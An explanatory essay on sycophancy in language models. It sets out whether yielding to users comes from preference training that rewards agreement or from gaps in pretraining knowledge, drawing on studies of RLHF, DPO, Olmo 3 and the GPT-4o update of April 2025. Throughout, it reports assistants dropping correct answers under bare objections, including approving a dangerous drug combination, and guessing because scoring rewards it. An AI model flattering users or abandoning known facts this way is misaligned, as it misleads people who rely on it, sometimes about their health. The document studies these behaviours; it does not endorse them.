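# Learned agreement or missing knowledge: telling apart two causes of yielding in language models, and choosing the remedy

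## What are the two causes, and why does it matter which one is at work?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Companies train some of these models further to act as assistants, which people consult on subjects such as medicine, law and homework. Since at least 2022, researchers have noticed that these models tend to side with the user. An assistant will often drop a correct answer because the user objects, even if the user gives no argument. Most researchers call this sycophancy and attribute it to training on human approval. Another explanation, which researchers have only recently begun to test, is that the model never knew the answer well.

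Suppose a user asks an assistant about taking two drugs together, and the assistant correctly warns that the combination is dangerous. The user insists that it is safe, and the assistant apologises and approves it. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to set out the problem.

At least two explanations fit that transcript. Perhaps the drug interaction appeared many times in the training text and the model gave "dangerous" nearly all of its probability, but later training had rewarded agreement so often that an objection was enough to reverse the answer. Or perhaps the drug hardly appeared in the data, in which case the warning was little better than a guess and the user's insistence was the best evidence the model had.

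A developer would want to know which cause is at work because the remedies differ. Training on more pharmacology text would do little for a model that already knows the fact. If the model lacks the fact, training it to keep its answers when users disagree would do harm, because it would stick to its guesses even when they're wrong.

Models can go along with a user against what they know. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, picked 50 drugs, ranging from very common to rare in pretraining text, and tested five models that could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. They asked each model to write a letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. The request makes no sense, since the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, and Llama3-8B complied 47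 times. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the models to recall how the names related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused with the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases. Missing knowledge therefore cannot account for the letters. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test measured compliance with a false request when the model had given no earlier answer, so we can't infer from it how often models abandon drug warnings for the same reason.

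### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage can change different things. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its makers published the data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from web pages and scientific papers, and its internal numbers (its weights) are adjusted to predict each next token better. This stage gives the model most of its factual knowledge and many habits of human writing, including how people argue, concede a point or defer to a doctor. The model has a knowledge gap where the data covered a fact or skill too thinly for it to learn reliably.

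A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It continues text, so given a question, it may answer or simply write more questions. Some base models, however, have already been trained on assistant-like text. After its initial pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which its developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare it for later training, and then a shorter stage on long documents. If such a base model yields to users, it could have learned to do so from the midtraining data as well as from ordinary web text.

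Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, training the model on example prompts with written responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. SFT teaches the form of an assistant's turn, including how long to answer, when to refuse, and what to do when someone complains. If the examples contain many gracious concessions, the model can learn to concede before any training that rewards it for pleasing a judge.

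Preference optimisation makes a model more likely to produce responses that a human or machine judge rated above others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared responses. Either method can teach agreement if the judges rate agreement highly. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users found it too eager to please. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

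The last common stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts mathematics problems, programs or precisely worded instructions, and it earns a reward when a check confirms the result, so the reward depends on correctness rather than approval. But solving a mathematics problem doesn't involve a user who pushes back, so we can't assume that this stage makes a model steadier in conversation. The released model is the checkpoint produced after all the stages.

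Not every developer keeps the stages this separate. OpenAI describes a single round of reinforcement learning that mixes rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. Isolating the effect of one stage requires checkpoints from before and after it, so most of the evidence on origins comes from fairly small open models.

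Post-training, which is everything after the base model, mainly changes what a model does with its knowledge. It took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for the larger Olmo 3, and pretraining in the broad sense took about 47. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three sets, but by as much as 17 points on the fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. So post-training can affect factual accuracy, but it is unlikely to teach a model a rare drug interaction that pretraining left out.

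### Describing a change of answer

Yielding here means any observable change in the model's answer towards the user, whatever the cause. Sycophancy is narrower and means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when the evidence does not warrant it. An assistant that revises a diagnosis because the user has mentioned a new symptom is right to yield.

Yielding also differs by when the user makes the claim. Deference to a claim in the prompt happens when the user suggests an answer before the model has given its own ("I think these are safe together, are they?") and the model goes along. Capitulation happens when the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. The objection is called bare if it offers neither a reason nor an alternative answer, such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues argue that deference and capitulation come from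 different parts of training, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

Both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can make a model waver, but only epistemic uncertainty points to a knowledge gap. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more knowledge would remove. For example, a model trained on little text about a drug is epistemically uncertain about its interactions, even though pharmacologists know them. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question itself. "Is this dose safe for my father?" has no single answer until the user gives his age, weight and kidney function, which more pretraining can't supply.

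A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to which cause is at work, because the model may be poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A poorly calibrated model may be very sure of something it hardly learned. If it yields, it would look like a model that knew the answer and had learned to agree, although the cause is missing knowledge.

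To measure how far a user moves a model, researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Zero means that two answers are level, and a positive number means that the first is ahead. Suppose the assistant gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.90 and "safe" 0.10 before the user objects, then 0.40 and 0.60 afterwards:

Before: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2  
After: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.4

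The model's firmness on this question is its lead before any pressure, 2.2. The push is how much the user's message reduced that lead, 2.6. The answer flipped because the push exceeded the lead. If the model had started at 0.99 against 0.01, its lead would have been 4.6, and the same push would have left it 2.0 ahead, with "dangerous" still at about 88%. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model changes its answer under pressure. It can be high because the pushes are large or because the model's leads were small to begin with, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

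### Three questions in one

People who ask why the assistant gave way on the drugs may be asking about origin (which stage of training made it disposed to yield), state (whether it was sure or unsure when it yielded), or remedy (what change would stop it from yielding). Much of the debate treats an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. On that view, preference training produces sycophancy, pretraining produces uncertainty, and each fault needs to be fixed at the stage where it began.

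That equation is a hypothesis to test against the evidence. Origin and state can combine in four ways, but the equation allows only two.

| | The disposition arose in pretraining | The disposition arose in later training |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sure of its answer | It reproduces a habit from human text, such as giving way to an expert | Training rewarded agreement until an objection could override a known fact |
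| The model is unsure | The data barely covered the drug, so the user's claim carries the day | Training taught it to concede, and the habit shows mostly where the answer was weak |

There is some evidence for both neglected possibilities. Yao and colleagues found that base models already give more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong, and that a user's suggestion shifts the log-odds of both firmly and weakly held answers. Preference training cannot have caused this. They also found that post-trained models abandon answers after a bare objection more often than their base models do, and most often when the answer was least firm. In that case, post-training created the tendency to yield, and uncertainty determined how often the models yielded.

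The origin of the yielding does not determine the remedy either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, conclude from their measurements that prevention should start with the data for pretraining and SFT. That may well be sensible, but later training may still be able to correct a habit that began early. Chen and colleagues sharply reduced compliance with false drug requests by fine-tuning two models on 300 examples, without first establishing where the compliance came from. If a model yields because it is unsure, a developer might go back to pretraining and add data, but could also connect the model to a reference source or train it to say that it does not know.

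### How the explanations developed

The earliest measurements did not clearly show that preference training was the cause. As Yao and colleagues recount, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions a user stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in large base versions of Google's PaLM. That year the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran the opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no such agreement.

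Preference training nevertheless became the standard explanation, largely because Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response. Yang and colleagues complain that later papers repeated the point without testing it against earlier training stages. Malmqvist's 2024 survey, *Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, still listed biased training data and a lack of grounded knowledge alongside RLHF as causes. In 2026, Guo and colleagues proposed separating sycophancy from uncertainty by measuring how unsure a model is before the user pushes back.

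Researchers increasingly disagree about which stage of training yielding comes from. Yang and colleagues give preference training a secondary role. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled at the DPO stage. Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that most model lineages yielded before post-training, which then raised average yielding in some lineages and lowered it in others. These findings differ too much to treat the stage of origin as settled.

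### Keeping the peace, or taking advice

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished two reasons people go along with others. Guo and colleagues liken sycophancy from alignment training to the first, normative influence, in which people conform to meet someone's expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule. They liken yielding under uncertainty to the second, informational influence, in which people accept what another person says as evidence about the world.

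Deutsch and Gerard's original experiment shows how one might separate the two causes. They asked 101 students to pick which of three lines matched a given length, after hearing or seeing three other people's answers. On two thirds of the trials, those answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Students copied an average of 7.08 errors when they sat face to face with the others, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. When the experimenters told students behind partitions that they formed a team and could win theatre tickets for making few errors, the average rose to 12.47. The lines were no harder to judge, so the extra errors seem to come from normative influence. Yet even the anonymous students without a team made more errors than people judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to informational influence, meaning that the students took the others' answers as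 evidence.

The match with language models is imperfect because uncertainty may make a person more open to both kinds of influence, as Deutsch and Gerard predicted. Their students copied more errors when they judged the lines from memory (2.60) than when the lines were in view (2.20). The gap between face-to-face and anonymous judgments was also wider from memory, which would fit with uncertainty strengthening the wish to fit in, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the drug case, an unsure assistant may therefore still be yielding out of learned agreement, with its uncertainty only making it easier to agree.

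Psychologists can also question a person again once the group has gone, but this test does not transfer well to language models. It works on people because informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion, according to the open textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*. A conversation does not change a model's weights, so if someone asks about the two drugs in a fresh chat, the original warning may well return, whichever cause was at work.

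Commitment also seems to affect people and models differently. Anonymous students who first wrote down their own judgment and signed it copied about 1.4 errors, against 5.92 without that step. But in the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested, "I think the answer is X" overturned far more correct answers when it came after the model had answered than when it came before.

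## How does preference training teach a model to agree?

Researchers usually explain learned agreement in three steps. Raters favour responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour them too, and optimisation makes them more common. Experiments since 2023 have tested each step and partly support this explanation. However, preference training has also made some kinds of agreement rarer, and one open model learned to capitulate from preference data that did not favour agreement.

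### What people reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all sided with users. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so the researchers then examined that feedback.

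They took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset that records which of two responses a person preferred. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight the regression gives that feature, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

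Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response was preferred, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. But the effect was small. No single feature moved the chance of being preferred more than about six percentage points from 50%, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The estimate also relies on GPT-4's labels, so if GPT-4 sometimes misjudged which response was true, some of the effect attributed to agreement could be due to truthfulness.

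In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They generated persuasive responses that agreed with the user, keeping the best of 4,096 samples each time, and compared them with truthful ones. The preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction above the agreeing response if the correction explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

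The researchers defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the misconception being true. The reward was therefore least reliable where a model was unsure or mistaken, and people struggled with the same items. Someone who knows no pharmacology can judge two answers about a rare drug interaction by little except their tone and persuasiveness. Some learned agreement may therefore begin with the judge's missing knowledge rather than the assistant's.

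### From choices to a reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when people's choices between responses produce a reward that favours agreement. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds that a person prefers the first. If people choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 56% of the time, the agreeing response's reward is higher by ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24.

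Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can make the two groups' mean rewards differ. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the agreeing response is preferred over all such pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, agreeing responses receive a higher mean reward. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still receive a lower mean reward if a few of them lose overwhelmingly.

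Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer responses that agree with the user. Raters may like a response that is supportive and spares the user embarrassment, even if they do not share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief, and so mistake agreement for accuracy. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

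### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

In RLHF, developers train the assistant to earn more reward without drifting too far from the model they started with. A number β sets the balance, with a larger β meaning stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues call the starting model the base policy, although in their experiments it had already been through supervised fine-tuning and so was not a base model.

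The ideal solution to this problem reweights the starting model's responses:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Every response keeps its place in the distribution, but those with high rewards gain probability at the expense of the rest. For any behaviour, the change in its frequency is:

change = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / Z

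The covariance runs over the starting model's responses. It is positive if responses that agree tend to have larger weights than responses that don't, and only then does agreement rise. If each response either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, m₁ is the average weight e^(β × reward) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among correcting responses. Under weak optimisation, whether the chance of agreeing rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher mean reward (the mean-reward-gap condition).

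Strong optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreeing responses have the higher average reward, if a few corrections are rewarded exceptionally well. Suppose every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 3, so corrections average 0.3. At β = 0.5, the average weight is 1.65 for agreement and 1.35 for correction, so agreement rises. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 1, the weights are 2.72 and 2.91, so agreement falls.

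The factor p(1 − p) connects learned agreement to missing knowledge. It is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user. Suppose the extra reward for agreeing, multiplied by optimisation strength, equals 1, and the responses are otherwise equal. The odds of agreeing then grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, whatever they were before. On a question where the model would have agreed with probability 0.40, the probability rises to 0.64 (odds from 0.67 to 1.81), while a starting probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.027 (odds from 0.0101 to 0.0275).

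| Chance of agreeing before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance of agreeing after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −3.6 | 0.027 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | −2.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.96 | 6 |

Every row moves by one unit of log-odds. But if the rows are four drug combinations that a user wrongly believes to be safe, only the third changes from a probable warning to a probable approval. The reward caused this change, and the model's weak knowledge determined where it did the most damage. A developer who examined the finished assistant would find that it yielded mostly on drugs it had learned little about, and might blame the pretraining data. Yielding that clusters on uncertain questions therefore does not rule out preference training as the cause.

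A one-unit shift is a reasonable assumption. A 56% preference implies a gap of 0.24, so the shift would require a β of about 4. Stronger optimisation could overturn the model's answers even on well-known facts, since a shift of 4.6 units would raise the 0.01 in the first row to 0.50.

The example simplifies in ways that matter for telling the causes apart. The starting probability p is the chance that the model agrees once the user has stated a view, so it reflects more than ignorance. A model that knows a fact could still start at 0.40 because earlier training taught it to defer. The example also gives every question the same reward gap, but the misconception experiment suggests that the gap favours agreement more on harder questions, which would concentrate the damage on those questions even further. Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately. In a real network all prompts share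 the same weights, so a model that learns to concede on doubtful questions could also start conceding on questions it can answer.

### What optimisation did in practice

Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy while optimising against preference models. Feedback sycophancy means judging a text more kindly because the user likes it. Answer sycophancy means deferring to an answer the user suggests. Mimicry means repeating the user's mistake, here attributing a poem to the wrong poet. In these experiments, they did not measure whether models gave in when asked "Are you sure?"

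They first used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the preference model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew to 32, answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. But the Claude 2 preference model still picked more sycophantic responses than it did when given a prefix that asked for truthful answers. So selecting by the ordinary scores reduced some sycophancy, but less than it could have.

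Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy more than others, and the pattern differed between models. During the training of Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose, but Sharma and colleagues report no comparable rise in answer sycophancy. When they repeated the measurement on a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with another preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so they suspected that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contributed. These results do not support the claim that optimising for human approval increases every kind of agreement. The models date from 2023 and earlier, so the results are best read as history.

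The covariance condition would predict mixed results, because the reward gap can differ between prompts. Shapira and colleagues measured this gap on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from a model instructed to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of them, and slightly more often when the user objected to an earlier answer.

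Best-of-N sampling increased agreement on prompts where the gap favoured agreeing and reduced it on the others. An assistant trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also agreed more often overall than the fine-tuned model it came from. A minority of prompts can raise the overall rate if their gaps are larger or the starting model was closer to evenly split on them.

The 30–40% figure is a rough estimate. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, so the reward models may have been scoring encouragement or confidence. Developers often use much larger reward models than those tested. Some prompts also contained no error to correct, such as one in which the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the predicted rise, but they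 did not train a model with it.

### Capitulation from neutral data

Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to people who reward agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues found that it can also arise without such people. They tested the checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook proved it wrong. None of the objections named an alternative answer. All 49 models in the study answered all the questions correctly before the challenge, so the questions were fairly easy, though the researchers did not measure each model's confidence in its answers.

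After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers. After DPO it abandoned 32%, and the rate stayed about the same through the final stage of reinforcement learning. The rate rose only when the user objected without naming an alternative answer. When the user named a particular wrong option, the model already switched 97.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase.

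Olmo 3's developers built half of the DPO data with a method called delta learning. A strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response, with the developers expecting the student to learn from the difference in quality. For most of the other half, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned checkpoint on each half separately. The delta learning half raised the rate more than the full dataset did, while the judged half raised it less than half as much as the full dataset.

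The teachers differed in how often they gave way as well as in quality. Qwen3-32B gave way on 13.6% of the test questions and Qwen3-0.6B on only 0.6%. DPO in effect rewards each response according to how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. If one teacher writes all the chosen responses and the other all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the first teacher's probability of writing the response divided by the second's. Any habit more common in the first teacher is therefore rewarded, even if it never comes up in the training prompts.

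To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). With the original Qwen3 pair, the student gave way on 35–38% of questions, far more than either teacher, so it had not simply copied the one that wrote the chosen responses. When the labels were reversed, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. But that student's score on the full set of test questions also dropped from 56% to 39%, largely because it had adopted a wordy style that ran past the length limit.

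A correlation across teachers doesn't show whether the student picks up their tendency to give way or something that tends to accompany it, such as size. Two pairs of teachers in the results give conflicting evidence. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 gives way more often than the 32-billion-parameter version, and choosing the smaller model's responses produced the student that gave way more (18% against 12%), which fits the researchers' explanation. However, Qwen3-4B gives way slightly more often than Qwen3-14B (6.7% against 5.3%), yet choosing the larger model's responses raised the student's rate to 24.5% and choosing the smaller model's lowered it to 6.6%, so in that family the direction followed size. The teachers' rates are a good predictor of the student's, but they may not be the whole cause.

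Preference optimisation does not always have this effect. In Tülu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% at the DPO stage. Its developers had built the preference data from judged responses from many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but rebuilt the data with the two Qwen3 teachers, the rate rose to 27%.

Six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) brought Olmo 3 to about the same rate as DPO did, or higher. Fine-tuning on the good responses alone brought it only to 21%, so the contrast seems to cause much of the effect.

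#### Looking for the examples responsible

A search of the multi-turn examples, which made up only 4% of the data, found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. The preferred response did not give up a correct answer in any of them.

Blank and colleagues also checked directly for the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. They had a language model judge how far each response endorsed the view in the user's message. It found agreement in about 6% of the chosen responses and about 6% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a true premise. The student learned to capitulate even though, by this measure, the data favored accuracy.

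This finding undermines the first step in the usual explanation, at least for Olmo 3, but not the amplification result. The covariance condition applies to any behaviour and any reward, so the reward need not come from people who like agreement. The rewards implied by DPO could favour conceding after an objection as a by-product of favouring other traits that distinguish Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B.

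It also makes the data hard to clean. The researchers recorded how the model's internal activations changed between the fine-tuned and DPO checkpoints, then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. Removing up to 60,000 of these pairs barely affected capitulation, although in earlier work by others the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. They then did the opposite and trained students on the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. These students gave way at most three points more often than students trained on 25,000 random pairs.

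Results from random subsets explain why filtering has so little effect. The rate was 14% with 10,000 delta-learning pairs, 27% with 50,000, and 31% with 75,000, which is about the level of the full DPO checkpoint. If every pair carries a little of the signal, removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs leaves more than enough to reach that level. All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the tests covered only multiple-choice questions, so larger assistants in open conversation may behave differently.

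### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case is closer to the original chain. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. By 27 April it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

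In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which had produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account on 2 May added that the update had included better use of memory and fresher data as well as the reward based on users' clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought the problem might have come from their combined effect on the main reward signal.

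The reward-gap condition offers a simple reading of OpenAI's account. If the main signal favours correction and the clicks favour agreement, optimisation pushes the model towards whichever scores higher when the two are combined. The people clicking had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that arrangement. But OpenAI did not report the effect of each change separately, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown. Its account also concerns flattery and emotional validation, and gives no figures on how often the model dropped correct answers.

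The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their clicks, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

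## How do gaps in training data leave a model unsure, and what does post-training do to that uncertainty?

The other explanation for yielding is missing knowledge, which begins in pretraining when the text hardly covers a fact. Researchers can explain fairly well how thin coverage leaves a base model unsure. But post-training often makes the released models that people talk to appear surer than their knowledge justifies.

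### From thin coverage to an uncertain answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model that had learned the date would have repeated it. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time because its probability was spread over many dates.

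During pretraining, a model learns to give each possible continuation of a text roughly the probability it has in the training data. Many pages mention Einstein's birthday, so the model gives nearly all of the probability to that date. If a person's birthday never appears, the model can still learn that a date follows "was born on", but not which date.

Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the training text contains no falsehoods. They compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the source of the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible falsehoods) and otherwise rejects it. The two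 tasks are then related as follows:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share misclassified − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the source. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if the two totals differed, simply scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down could improve its predictions.

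A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false statements. It can accept a falsehood, which means it gives that falsehood enough probability to write it sometimes. It can also reject a truth, which means it gives low probability to a true statement in the source. A calibrated model must give its low-probability statements, as a group, about as much probability as the source does. Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths in that group, so much of what the model writes from it is false.

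For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model's error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in its training data. Suppose the model learns from 100 statements about birthdays: 50 about one celebrity, three about each of ten lesser-known people, and one about each of 20 others. The people mentioned once account for 20% of the statements, a share called the singleton rate. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source is about someone not yet mentioned. The model can only guess that person's birthday and will be right about one time in 365, so it should get about 20% of birthday statements from this source wrong.

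The formal bound subtracts corrections for chance:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 statements, the corrections are larger than the singleton rate, so the bound is negative and uninformative. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ.

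Drug interactions are less arbitrary than birthdays, since drugs of the same class often interact in similar ways. A model may therefore do better on an unfamiliar pair of drugs than this calculation suggests.

### Objections, and why models guess

The bound does not explain every invented fact. Book and article references usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made them up. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), raises this case and suggests that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database would. These extra errors are consistent with a lower bound, but they show that repetition doesn't guarantee learning.

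*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to the theory's assumption of calibration, which an earlier version also made. A model that is 70% sure of an answer would be right most often if it always gave that answer, so there is no reason to want it to give it only 70% of the time. This is a good argument about what a model should do, but the bound concerns what pretraining produces. Kalai and colleagues agree that a finished assistant should not be calibrated in this sense.

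Other researchers consider such errors unavoidable. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes them to model architecture, citing a proof that no computable model can learn every computable function. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This answers the claim that a model must state falsehoods, but abstaining does not supply the missing knowledge.

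Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely abstain because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks listed in their 2025 preprint grade this way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

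In another test, Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Both also fell for models from Google, xAI and Anthropic. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would have rejected the method. These results show that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but they don't show how much of any model's guessing that scoring causes.

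The habit of guessing matters for yielding because an assistant that had said "I don't know" about the two drugs would have had no answer to abandon. If it guesses instead, it gives the user a firm warning and then withdraws it, which looks like flattery.

### Different gaps leave different traces

Thin coverage is only one way pretraining can leave a model without the right answer. The table illustrates five kinds of gap with the drug example. The last column contains inferences from how pretraining works, not measurements.

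| Kind of gap | What the pretraining text offered | Likely state of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Little or nothing about this pair of drugs | Unsure, or leaning towards what is usual for similar drugs |
| Conflicting sources | Some pages call the pair safe, others dangerous | Divided roughly as the pages are |
| Outdated fact | Many old pages call it safe, a few new ones report the danger | Fairly sure of the old answer |
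| Repeated error | Most pages make the same mistake | Sure and wrong |
| Missing skill | The relevant facts, but too little to learn how to calculate a safe dose | Inconsistent, or wrong in the same way each time |

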